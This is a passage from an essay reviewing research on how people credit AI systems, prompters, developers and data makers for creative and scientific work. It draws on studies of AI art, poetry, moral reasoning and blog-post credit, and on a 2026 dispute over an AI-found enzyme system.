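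In Mirnig and colleagues' own experiment, a NAO robot interviewed people and then gave them LEGO building tasks. It made no errors with some participants and eight with others, four of them technical failures and four violations of social norms. The researchers also give an example from an earlier study, in which a robot bartender signals that it has understood an order and then asks for it again.

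The researchers expected the faulty robot to seem more humanlike and less intelligent. Participants noticed its mistakes and liked it significantly more, but it didn't seem significantly more or less humanlike or intelligent to them. The lack of a difference in humanlikeness counts against the simple idea that malfunction suggests a mind, although humanlikeness isn't the same as agency. The mixture of errors may also have hidden an effect, if people took some for accidents and others for choices.

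Other robot experiments that Mirnig and colleagues review had results that conflict with theirs and with each other. In one, a faulty robot did seem less intelligent, yet people enjoyed the interaction more. In another, a robot seemed more humanlike when its gestures did not match its words. It would be hard to draw a general rule about errors from these results, let alone one about error-free performance.

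### When excellent work is also surprising

Applying these studies to high-quality output requires assuming that better work is less surprising. This is roughly true of tasks such as transcribing speech, correcting spelling and translating routine documents, where users can recognise a right result and a system improves by producing it more often. For these tasks, output quality is closely tied to reliability, meaning how consistently a system does what people expect. People can stop noticing a reliable spelling checker, much as drivers stop noticing that their car starts every morning.

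Excellent work can also be surprising, such as a proof that takes a route no mathematician had considered or a picture that its prompter hadn't imagined. The surprise may be part of what makes the work excellent. On the effectance account, people should then see more of a mind in the system, because they have more to explain. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes a related idea, that unpredictable behaviour makes something seem autonomous, which leads people to attribute other human characteristics to it.

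The negativity bias is less clear evidence either way. It implies that a brilliant proof should suggest an agent less strongly than an equally unexpected disaster would. But Hamlin and Baron note in their review of research on adults that particularly good outcomes can also suggest an agent, though less strongly. A long proof also looks planned in a way that a lucky coin toss doesn't, and these experiments didn't examine that difference.

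Predictability also takes time to notice. A visitor who sees one picture at a state fair can judge whether it is beautiful, but cannot tell whether the program usually produces beautiful pictures. The argument therefore applies best to people who repeatedly use a system for tasks with a recognisable right answer. It applies poorly to a single impressive work, which is what participants saw in Malecki and colleagues' experiment on AI art. It hardly applies to open-ended requests, such as for a poem, where the user has no particular result in mind.

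Jason Allen's remarks about Midjourney partly fit this. He spoke of an "otherworldly force" when describing his early experiments with the program. He compared it to a paintbrush after working with it at length, when he presumably had a better idea of what it would do. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, suggest that people may similarly attribute more human qualities to a robot at first because it is new to them, and fewer later as they gain experience and better understand its mechanism. But Allen also said that "A.I. won" after all that work, and in the research on ChatGPT that Ladak and colleagues reviewed, a little exposure raised ratings of its agency.

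Experience might not make an AI system seem mindless, partly because its workings remain obscure even when its results don't surprise anyone. *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics*, a paper on service robots, counts unknown or unobservable causes as a source of uncertainty, along with novelty and unexpected behaviour. A driver can learn roughly why a car starts, but few people who get a correct answer from a chatbot could say how it produced it, and those who wonder about it still have something to explain.

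The robot studies can't show how much this matters, because they used simple machines with narrow tasks and few behaviours. Experiments with language models provide only indirect evidence. In the study by Kadambi and colleagues, a chatbot instructed to be minimally competent seemed no more humanlike than a highly competent one. If failure in general suggested a mind, the less competent chatbot should have seemed more humanlike. However, it was incompetent throughout the conversation, so its failures were perhaps not very surprising.

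The translation experiment by Mao and colleagues is a more serious problem for the argument. Readers of the simple stories gave TransLingo a higher agency score when its output was more faithful, even though better translation should mean fewer surprises. But they encountered it only briefly, and people who used such a program every day might gradually see less agency in it.

To test whether predictability makes a chatbot seem less like an agent, researchers could have people use one for several weeks and vary the quality of its answers separately from their consistency. Some participants would get consistently excellent answers, and others would get answers that were just as good on average but varied unpredictably in approach. If only the first group came to see the chatbot as less like an agent, the cause would be predictability rather than quality.

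## Good work by an unknown maker is taken for human work

An AI system can also go uncredited because nobody considers that it might have made the work. The judges at the Colorado fair did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, so they had no reason to divide the credit for Allen's picture between him and the program. When authorship is hidden, people tend to assume that a human made the work, more often so when they like it.

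Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what people assume when nobody mentions AI. They showed 647 Americans an email, such as a thank-you note or a job application, from someone called Alex. ChatGPT had in fact written it. They then told some participants that Alex had written the email word by word, some that a chatbot had generated all of it, and some nothing about its origin. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and skill.

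People who were told nothing about the email's origin rated Alex about as highly as people who believed Alex had written every word (0.43 and 0.39 on a standardised scale). People who knew about the chatbot rated Alex far lower (−0.94). Yet 46% of the participants had used such a tool for their own messages in the previous two weeks. The experiment shows that people by default credit the person whose name is on the work. It doesn't show whether better work increases that credit, because it didn't vary the quality of the email.

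### Favourite pictures seem human

The largest study of how people's liking for a work relates to who they think made it uses answers to an online quiz. In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made. According to the blog's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the organiser chose prestigious human works and threw out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands. That made the quiz harder than spotting AI pictures in everyday life. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

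In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants, who judged pictures and could then name a favourite. Of the 9,152 who named a picture whose maker they had also guessed, 76.6% thought a human had made it. Participants who preferred something else thought a human had made those same pictures only 54.6% of the time.

Part of that gap could arise because some people say "human" more readily than others. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression that adjusts for how often each participant said "human" and how often participants said it about each picture. Suppose half of all participants think a human made a certain picture, and one participant says "human" 10 percentage points more often than average. The regression would predict a 60% chance that this participant says a human made the picture. If it is also their favourite, the chance rises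 to about 82%, because the estimated difference for favourites was 22.1 points.

The difference was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5.3 to 38.1 points. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4), so it can't simply reflect people recognising real human art. The most popular picture, *Riverside Cafe*, was AI-made, and 88% of the people who chose it thought a human had made it, compared with 67% of everyone else. Having seen the pictures before doesn't explain the difference either, since it was 22.6 points among people who had seen none of them. A taste for styles that look human explains little of it. When Chen and colleagues compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human, the difference was still 19 to 20 points.

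But the 22.1 points measure personal liking rather than output quality, because the regression removes whatever participants in general see in a picture, including any quality they agree on. Comparing the pictures with each other is closer to a test of quality, and it shows a weaker pattern. Across the 26 AI-made pictures, the number of people who chose a picture as their favourite correlates at only about 0.32 with the share who thought it human, and with so few pictures this could be chance. *Ancient Gate* was among the ten most popular pictures in the quiz, yet fewer people took it for human work than any other picture.

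In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz endorses the writer Max Read's objection that the quiz measured reactions to image files without context, not reactions to art. This is a good reason not to apply the result to galleries, but people scrolling through social media often see pictures with similarly little context.

### Poems rated before the guess

Participants in the quiz chose their favourite picture after guessing who had made each one, so they may have chosen from those they already believed were made by humans. To see whether the pattern also appears when the order is reversed, Chen and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. In the relevant part, 230 people read five poems by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the styles of other poets. They rated each poem and then guessed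 whether a human or an AI had written it.

When people rated a poem one point higher on a seven-point quality scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it. This figure again comes from comparisons within the same person and the same poem. The increase was nearly identical for AI poems (11.7) and human poems (11.4).

Participants nonetheless rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 on average against 4.18. Anyone who took quality as a sign of a human poet was therefore likely to guess wrong, and participants attributed 61% of the AI poems to humans, compared with 55% of the human poems. This is closer to a finding about output quality, because readers more often attributed the better-rated set to humans. But the two sets differed in many other ways, and there were only ten poems. If quality had mattered as much between poems as it did within them, the rating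 gap of 1.12 points would have produced a difference of about 13 percentage points instead of six. Other features of the AI poems may have helped some readers recognize them as AI.

Davis (2024) argues in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that the AI poems weren't good. He may be right, but the guesses depended on ordinary readers' opinions of the poems, not a critic's.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Czech. In the study, 126 people judged stanzas that either a Czech poet or GPT-4.5 had written to continue an existing poem. On a five-step scale starting at zero, liking averaged 2.3 for stanzas that participants attributed to a human and 1.0 for those they attributed to AI. But participants liked the stanzas that AI had actually written more than the human ones (2.0 against 1.4).

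### Does liking lead to the belief, or the belief to liking?

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, which have different implications for whether good work leads people to credit a human.

One possible explanation is that people enjoy a picture more because they already think a human made it, much as they prefer pictures with a human label. When Porter and Machery told other participants who had supposedly written the poems, those who read that the poems were by named poets rated them 0.81 points higher than those who read that they were by an AI program. Participants who had to guess rated the poems they attributed to humans 0.89 points higher than the others, a similar gap. In the picture quiz, the favourite effect was also strongest among people with the lowest opinion of AI art (24.8 points). If this effect of belief were the whole explanation, better work would not lead anyone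 to credit a human.

People may instead treat their liking for a picture as evidence that a human made it. Someone who thinks that art requires feeling and intention, and that machines have neither, may reason that a picture that moves them must be by a person. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. This explanation best fits the idea that good output reduces the credit a system gets. It would account for the 16.6-point difference that remained among people with the highest opinion of AI art, who presumably had less reason to enjoy a picture more because they believed a human made it.

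When participants explained a guess by mentioning beauty, soul, emotion or similar merits, they had guessed "human" 80% of the time for pictures and 90% for poems. But only 1.7% of the explanations for pictures mentioned such merits, while 13.9% mentioned technical clues such as badly drawn hands. Still, liking a work may influence people's guesses without their noticing.

It's also possible that something else in a person's response to the work affects both judgements. A viewer who senses a deliberate composition may like the picture for that reason and also infer a human artist. Liking the picture would then not cause the inference, although the features that make the work good still might.

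Finally, people may want their answers to be consistent. If they have called a picture human-made, they may feel some pressure to praise it, or the other way round. An earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, randomly varied whether 65 people first rated images or first guessed their source. The order made no difference, which fits this explanation, but the other explanations could also produce that result.

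We can't tell from these data which explanation is right, because neither the quiz nor the poetry experiment changed how much people liked a work while keeping the work the same. Asking for the rating first doesn't solve the problem, since readers may guess whether a poem is by a human or an AI before they finish the first stanza. Participants in the poetry experiment were even told on the consent form that the study was about perceptions of authorship.

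Chen and colleagues propose an experiment based on research into mood. People in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives, but the effect is smaller if someone points out what caused the mood. Researchers could give people an unrelated source of pleasure while they look at a picture, and point out that source to some of them. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, pointing out the source should weaken the link between liking the picture and guessing "human". If people's belief about the maker instead affects how much they like the picture, pointing out the source should make little difference.

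### When better answers did not pass as human

People can take their liking for a piece of work as a sign that a human made it only if they expect machines to do worse. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, studied a task where people may expect machines to do better. They gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and an undergraduate wrote the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68.

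Before participants knew that AI was involved, they rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, though not more compassionate. The researchers then asked who they thought had written the passages, without listing AI as an option. Only seven people suggested AI, and more than half thought undergraduates had written all the passages.

The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four in five were right more than half the time. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their higher quality.

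Another of their results makes me-too explanations based on quality less convincing.

Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly when the act harmed someone than when it only broke a social convention. If quality had been the clue, the answers about harm should have been easier to identify, but they were slightly harder (about 70% correct, against 73%). Participants most often mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's passages were longer (405 characters on average, against 324). The researchers did not vary quality separately from style, so they couldn't tell which clue people used.

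Highly rated work did not pass as human once people knew that a machine had written half of it. Some people may treat quality as a sign of AI. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, many raters who guessed wrongly said they had underestimated the students or overestimated ChatGPT, which suggests that they expected the better essays to be ChatGPT's. In the picture quiz, 477 people said their main strategy was to treat technically impressive art as AI-made. Even they were 17.1 points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, so loving a picture may lead people to guess that a human made it, even if being impressed by one leads them to guess AI.

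Experience with AI may also make its work easier to recognise, though better models may make it harder again. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing were good at identifying AI-written non-fiction. The favourite effect was only 7.4 points among the 63 quiz participants who described AI art as their job or greatest passion, but the group is too small for a precise estimate. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared imitations of 30 authors by AI and by expert human writers, and favoured the quality of the AI versions for 28 of the authors.

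### An unrecognised machine is not a tool

To see an AI system as a tool, people have to know that it was involved and believe that it only carried out someone else's purposes. Someone who thinks a person painted *Riverside Cafe* doesn't know that a system generated it, so they don't see that system as a tool. They may still see it as an agent when they learn the truth. None of these studies measured how much agency people attributed to the AI.

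The writers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) did learn afterwards that AI had written the passages they had preferred to human ones. One had "never thought a machine would be capable of style" and found the discovery scary, which doesn't sound like a reaction to a mere tool. Several others decided that the value of writing lies in process, intention and human experience rather than in how the text reads. The writers were commenting on writing, not rating the system's agency, but their comments suggest that the same discovery can raise one person's opinion of the machine and lead another to look elsewhere for the value of writing.

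Not knowing who made a work could still indirectly support the view of AI as a mere tool. If people attribute AI's best work to humans, they will judge AI mainly by the weaker work they recognise. Among quiz participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those people thought a human had made it. For those who thought so, their favourite picture gave them no reason to think better of AI. The quiz did not measure whether they would have seen more agency in the system if they had known it made the picture.

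## Who gets the credit when AI's part is known

The second step of the claim is that when people know an AI system took part in good work, they admire a person for it, either the prompter or someone at the developer. Several experiments bear on how people divide the credit, but the researchers varied how they described the system, whether anyone used AI at all, or what other work people had just seen. They did not test how credit changed with the quality of the AI work. Their results are therefore better evidence of who can get credit than of whether quality affects who gets it.

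### The candidates

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The auction house had announced that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists the people this left out. The Paris art collective Obvious selected, printed, marketed and sold the picture, and received all the money. Ian Goodfellow had invented the type of program behind it, and three other researchers had developed the version that generated it. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had written code for making Renaissance-style pictures and put it online, and Obvious apparently reused it with light changes. The program had learned from old masters' paintings on the website WikiArt.

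Work made with today's generators usually has four candidates for credit. The system turns instructions into a picture or text and fills in the many details they leave open. The prompter has the idea, writes the instructions and chooses which result to keep. The developer designs and trains the system, usually long before anyone requests the work. The makers of the training data painted or wrote the examples the system learned from, often without knowing that a developer would use them.

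One party can fill several of these roles, and some works involve other parties, such as a client who commissioned the piece. If people stop admiring the system, they may instead admire the prompter, the engineers, the painters, or nobody.

### One system described in two ways

Epstein and colleagues based an experiment on the story of the portrait, with five parties: an artist who trained the program, a curator who chose the picture and took it to auction, a technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, a crowd of people who made the images it learned from, and the AI system itself. The artist is only a rough equivalent of today's prompter, because no one in the story wrote prompts.

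In their first study, all participants read the same account of how the picture was made. Some then read that it sold at a prestigious auction house, while others read that it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated how responsible each party was and answered four questions about how humanlike the AI seemed. Those who rated the AI's humanlikeness above the median gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest.

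The evidence is weaker on responsibility for a success, which is close to what most people mean by credit. Among people who read about the fine, humanlikeness and the AI's responsibility correlated at 0.50. Among those who read about the sale, the correlation was 0.21, which could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

The people who saw the AI as more humanlike rated it as more responsible, but they also rated the technologist and the crowd as more responsible, and the artist about the same. This conflicts with the idea that credit is a fixed sum, which the claim's third step depends on. However, some people may give high ratings to everything, in which case we could learn little from the pattern about how they think of AI.

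The second study avoided this problem by varying the description. Some participants read about an AI tool that a human artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted for itself. Epstein and colleagues confirmed that the second description made the AI seem more humanlike. Participants who read it held the AI and the technologist more responsible, and the artist less responsible, than those who read about the tool. The pattern was similar for the sale and the fine.

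Participants also divided $400,000, as an award or a fine, among the four human parties. Those who read the agent description again assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist. Under both descriptions, participants on average assigned the most to the artist, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

Epstein and colleagues varied how the system was described but not the quality of the picture, so their result can't show that good work makes a system look like a tool. It instead supports the idea that people first see a system as a tool and then give more credit to the person who used it.

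Even that conclusion needs some care, because the two versions differed in behaviour as well as vocabulary. A human manipulated the AI in the tool version, while the AI acted independently in the agent version. Readers who gave the artist less credit may just have noticed that the artist did less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of humanlike language from that of agent-like behaviour.

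The technologist got more credit when the system sounded like an agent than when it sounded like a tool. This fits poorly with the version of the claim in which crediting the developer makes people see less agency in the system, since we might then expect the opposite result. Perhaps people are more impressed by someone who can build a machine that works on its own. If so, admiration for a company and perceived agency in its product could rise together, and only credit for the person using the product would compete with either.

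### When a rating rises and a share falls

Whether a system gains or loses credit can depend on how a researcher asks about it. Suppose people rate how much credit the system and the prompter each deserve on separate scales from 0 to 100, first for a mediocre picture and then for an excellent one.

| | Mediocre picture | Excellent picture |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to the system | 40 | 45 |
| Credit to the prompter | 60 | 80 |
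| Total | 100 | 125 |
| System's share of the total | 40% | 36% |

The system's rating rose by five points, so a researcher who used separate ratings would report that the system got more credit for better work. Another researcher might ask the same people to divide 100 points between the prompter and the system. If they divided the points in the same proportions as their ratings, the system would get 40 points for the mediocre picture and 36 for the excellent one. This researcher would report that credit shifted to the prompter, although nobody thought less of the system.

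A party's share falls whenever its credit grows by a smaller proportion than everyone else's. The system's credit grew by an eighth and the prompter's by a third. The system would have needed a rating of about 53 to keep its 40% share, so someone who measured only shares would see any smaller rise as a loss.

Separate ratings also have a weakness, because people who like a picture may rate everyone connected with it more highly, which can hide a change in whom they think mattered most. Asking people to divide the credit into shares removes this effect, but then one party's share can rise only if another's falls.

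In the first study by Epstein and colleagues, the artist's responsibility rating was about the same whether or not people saw the AI as humanlike. But people who saw it as humanlike gave the other parties higher ratings, so the artist's share of the responsibility was lower. The study therefore supports the claim that the artist loses credit when the AI seems humanlike only if "credit" means the artist's share rather than the rating.

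The claim about tools depends on whether people judge a system's agency by how much it did or by how it compares with the person beside it. In the first case, the invented change from 40 to 45 should make the system seem slightly more like an agent. In the second, the fall from 40% to 36% could make it seem more like a tool. None of these experiments tested which way people judge it.

A 2023 experiment on collaboration also used a share measure. In it, 527 Americans looked at two paintings. The first was labeled as the work of either a human or an AI. Everyone then read that the second was by an artist called Avery Taylor, in collaboration with an AI program "capable of imagining and painting entirely of its own accord". They estimated who had done the work on a slider from "All AI Effort" to "All Human Effort".

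People attributed 54% of the effort to Taylor if they had just seen a painting labeled as AI-made, but only 37% if they had just seen one labeled as human-made. The researchers had checked beforehand that people found the two paintings similar in creativity and value, so a difference in quality can't explain the 17-point gap. The comparison itself seems to have changed how much of a joint work people saw as human.

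No group saw only the joint painting, so the AI comparison may have raised Taylor's share, the human comparison may have lowered it, or both. Because the slider divided effort between Taylor and the program, it can't show whether people thought Taylor had done more or the program had done less. Still, the result suggests that someone who uses AI may look like a bigger contributor as pictures made with little human help become more common, even if the quality of everyone's work stays the same.

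### Credit that nobody collects

An experiment shows that people who prompt an AI system don't necessarily get the credit that the system is denied, although the claim's second step has credit moving from the system to people. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore in the summer of 2023. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it.

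Robin had either written the post by hand with information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or generated it with a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information that could help many people or disinformation that could harm them. Each participant read one version. Those who read about a helpful post answered the question "How much of the credit does Robin deserve to take" on a scale from 0 to 100, and the others rated Robin's blame.

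The table compares each use of AI with writing by hand. The figures are differences in points, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

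Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the handwritten condition there. But Singaporeans gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one, much like the British and the Americans. In China the gap was only 5.1 points and could be due to chance.

Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit for a good result in all three countries with a comparison, but it did not clearly reduce the blame for a bad one in any of them. Earp and colleagues call this pattern the credit–blame asymmetry. They argue that a person must contribute effort, skill or creativity to earn credit, and AI can replace much of that. Carelessness is enough to deserve blame, and Robin was equally careless in every version. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

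British participants went further and blamed Robin more for a post made with AI than for a handwritten one. Earp and colleagues had not predicted this and can't explain it with their data. They also found that Robin received more blame than credit in every condition, including the handwritten one, where AI played no part. But participants rated credit and blame on different scales, so the changes in the table are better evidence for the asymmetry, because they compare credit with credit and blame with blame.

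Participants rated only Robin, so the ratings don't show whether the credit Robin lost went to the machine. Some of their comments suggest that it did. A 59-year-old American wrote that the model "did all of the work". Others complained that Robin had shown little effort or creativity, without suggesting that anyone else had earned the credit. Earp and colleagues worry about an "achievement gap", in which AI helps to produce valuable things that don't count as any person's achievement. People may then see a useful post as something welcome that nobody achieved.

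This complicates the claim because people can see AI as a mere tool without giving its user more credit. A person may think that a language model is a mere tool and also that Robin barely used it, and so give credit to neither. A survey that found little admiration for AI systems would therefore not show that the admiration had gone to their users.

The personalised model shows one way a prompter can regain credit. Robin earned about as much credit for using it as for writing a post by hand, despite doing no more work on the day than with a standard model. One Singaporean participant explained that the personalised model drew on "Robin's own work" instead of writing "statistically derived from the masses". Robin had both prompted the model and helped make its training data, and participants seem to have rewarded the second role. They may be willing to credit training data to its maker when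 that maker is a single person they can name. The thousands of strangers behind a standard model are harder to credit, and in the art experiments the crowd received the least credit.

Earp and colleagues told participants that the helpful post had really useful insights and went on to do a great deal of good, but they did not compare it with a mediocre post. A brilliant post might have earned Robin more credit, for good judgement in prompting, or less, if people concluded that Robin couldn't have written it. The experiment also took place when chatbots were still new to the public, and people who have since learned how much skill some prompting takes might give Robin more credit.

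The asymmetry gives prompters a reason not to disclose that they used AI. The experiment with emails from "Alex" showed that people give the sender full credit when they aren't told about AI. Prompters who admit to using a standard model risk losing that credit and are unlikely to be blamed any less.

### How people judge their own part

Prompters often rate their own contribution more highly than outsiders do. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published interviews that an AI had conducted with 125 creative professionals. Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, in *Who's driving?*, noticed that many interviewees described handing a large part of their work to AI but insisted that they were in charge. These users saw the AI as a tool, typically saying "I make all the decisions" or "I drive the creative process".

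To examine the mismatch, the researchers broke the interviews into short grammatical units and labelled the common ones as human or AI agency. "I make decision" counted as human agency and "I use AI" as AI agency. The share of units labelled as AI agency was high when people described how they worked and dropped when they said who controlled the creative decisions.

That drop is weak evidence of self-deception. The interviewer asked separately how AI fitted into the work and who made the decisions, and people naturally talk about AI when answering the first question and about deciding when answering the second. The labelling rule is also debatable, because it would count a painter who said "I use a brush" as giving agency to the brush.

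The researchers also asked nine experienced professionals to rate AI's part in 120 of the projects, without showing them the interviewees' statements about control. On average, the raters put AI's contribution at 32 for developing the ideas and 24 for authorship. In a quarter of the interviews, they rated its authorship at 40 or more. The raters thus gave AI a real but minority part in most of the work. This is compatible with the interviewees' belief that they were in control, because a person can control a project to which others contribute much, as a film director does with a camera crew.

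The raters found the task hard because they couldn't see the works, and they disagreed about what they were rating. A designer gave AI no authorship because it can't legally be an author. One interviewee had used AI in Photoshop to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress, finishing in 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The rater gave AI 90 for both ideas and authorship, although the idea had come from the client. Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results only weakly support the view that creative professionals underestimate AI's part.

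Tasks with right and wrong answers make it easier to see whether people claim their successes and disown their failures, a habit called self-serving attribution. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 students at a Chinese university 24 reasoning problems. A third worked alone, a third could consult ChatGPT, and a third could consult it but then had to answer three questions, including one about their own reason for the answer.

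After learning whether an answer was right, students rated four possible causes from 1 to 7. Ren averaged ability and effort into an internal score, and AI advice and task difficulty into an external score. The index of self-serving attribution is

½ × [(internal − external after right answers) + (external − internal after wrong answers)].

Suppose a student's internal score is 5.0 and external score is 4.5 after right answers, a difference of 0.5. After wrong answers, the external score is 4.8 and the internal score is 4.5, a difference of 0.3. The index is the average of the two differences, 0.4. An index of zero would mean no self-serving pattern on balance, and the highest possible value is 6.

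Students who consulted ChatGPT freely had an average index of 0.42, and those who had to reflect first had 0.21. The pattern is modest, and the reflection questions, which added about 18 seconds per problem, seem to have halved it. The index can't show whether AI makes people more self-serving, because students who worked alone had no AI advice to credit or blame. Ren therefore compared only the two groups that used ChatGPT.

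The word "bias" may also be unfair to the students. Those who freely consulted ChatGPT accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations, and a student who followed bad advice to a wrong answer is right to name the advice as a cause. The students who reflected accepted 40%, so they had fewer errors to blame on ChatGPT. That could have lowered their index even if they were no more modest than the others.

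Some of the reported figures don't seem to fit together, either. Ren reports that students who consulted ChatGPT freely agreed with it on 59% of problems. But ChatGPT was right 66.3% of the time for these students. Given how often they followed it when it was wrong, they would have had to agree with it on about 81% of all problems to reach their reported accuracy of 72.4%. The finding that these students underestimated their reliance on ChatGPT uses the 59% figure, so it needs checking before anyone builds on it.

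Research on the feeling of control gives the best hint that results affect how much credit users claim. In *Who did it?*, Didion, Wolski and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment by Tajima and colleagues in which a computer sometimes acted on a user's behalf. Users tended to claim correct outcomes as their own and attribute incorrect ones to the system. If the same holds for generative AI, users would claim more of the credit when the system makes fewer mistakes.

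Didion and colleagues tested something similar with pictures. They asked 28 people to move the face in an AI-generated picture of a lion or a person by clicking on it. Sometimes the face moved as expected. At other times it also changed, for example from a lion to a fox, or the picture became warped or unrecognisable. Participants then rated how strongly they felt they had created the result. Ratings were highest when the face simply moved and lowest when the picture became unrecognisable.

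Participants felt less like the creators of a clear picture of the wrong animal, a fox, than of a clear picture of the right one. How well the picture matched their expectations seems to have mattered at least as much as how good it looked. Better systems often follow instructions more closely, and to that extent their users may feel more like authors and treat the system more like a tool. A picture that is excellent because it surprises the user should have the opposite effect. The participants made very simple edits, however, and Didion and colleagues did not ask them how much agency they saw in the program.

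### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

A scientific announcement in September 2026 started a public argument about credit that involved all four candidates. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an enzyme system linked to a series of DNA repeats. The pattern resembles CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA and which is now used in gene-editing medicines. Anthropic wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that an AI agent spotted the repeats by eye.

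Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on the same enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, questioned that account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that research. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026), he said that the team had studied the enzyme system for four years, had not yet published its findings, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three years. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work.

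Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its molecular biology team had no access to records of that input. If so, the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the search by either route. Scientific groups also often find the same thing independently.

That reply concerns the Copenhagen team's work, not how closely Anthropic's own scientists guided the search. The announcement is somewhat ambiguous about that guidance. It describes the scientists' part in this discovery as only high-level direction, but the laboratory's general approach as one in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process".

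Help from either the Copenhagen team or Anthropic's scientists would move credit from Claude to people. If the Copenhagen team's unpublished work had influenced the model, the team would deserve credit much as the makers of training data do. Anthropic's scientists would deserve credit as prompters if they had steered the agents closely. By Anthropic's account, Claude deserves most of the credit, and some of that credit presumably reflects on the company that built it. Describing AI as an agent also helped the technologist in the art experiment. A developer that also does the prompting may therefore lose little by describing its own scientists' role as small.

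Both sides had something at stake, as Allen did when he compared Midjourney to a paintbrush. Anthropic sells Claude, and Mestre stood to lose priority for four years of work. Their statements are poor evidence of how a reader with no stake would divide the credit, and the reports don't include a survey of such readers.

The quality of the finding didn't start the argument either, since nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. If they turn out to be as useful as CRISPR, the finding will look far better, but who did what will not have changed. Researchers could test whether a better result changes who gets the credit by asking the public to rate Claude, Anthropic's scientists and the Copenhagen team now, and then again after such news.

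## Changing the standard for agency as machines improve

People could also come to see a system as more of a tool while still crediting it, rather than a prompter or developer, with the work. This would happen if they changed what they count as a sign of mind. For example, someone who used to think that proving a hard theorem takes planning and judgement might decide, after a machine proves one, that it takes only computation, and so see less agency in the machine.

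### Whatever machines haven't done yet

People often quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, and Douglas Hofstadter cited the remark in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. On his website's *CV* page, Tesler says he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970.

Tesler's original statement was about minds, while the popular version is about which programs people call AI. His explanation is that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. Others later named this pattern the "AI effect".

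AlphaZero's low agency ratings fit Tesler's remark, but they can't show that anyone changed their standard, because nobody had asked the same raters before machines mastered chess how much planning the game requires.

### What people call essential to being human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin use "AI effect" for a slightly different pattern, which they tested in experiments published in 2023. They started the work after noticing that, when the program AlphaGo was beating top players of the board game Go, conversations about it tended to drift to what AI still couldn't do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

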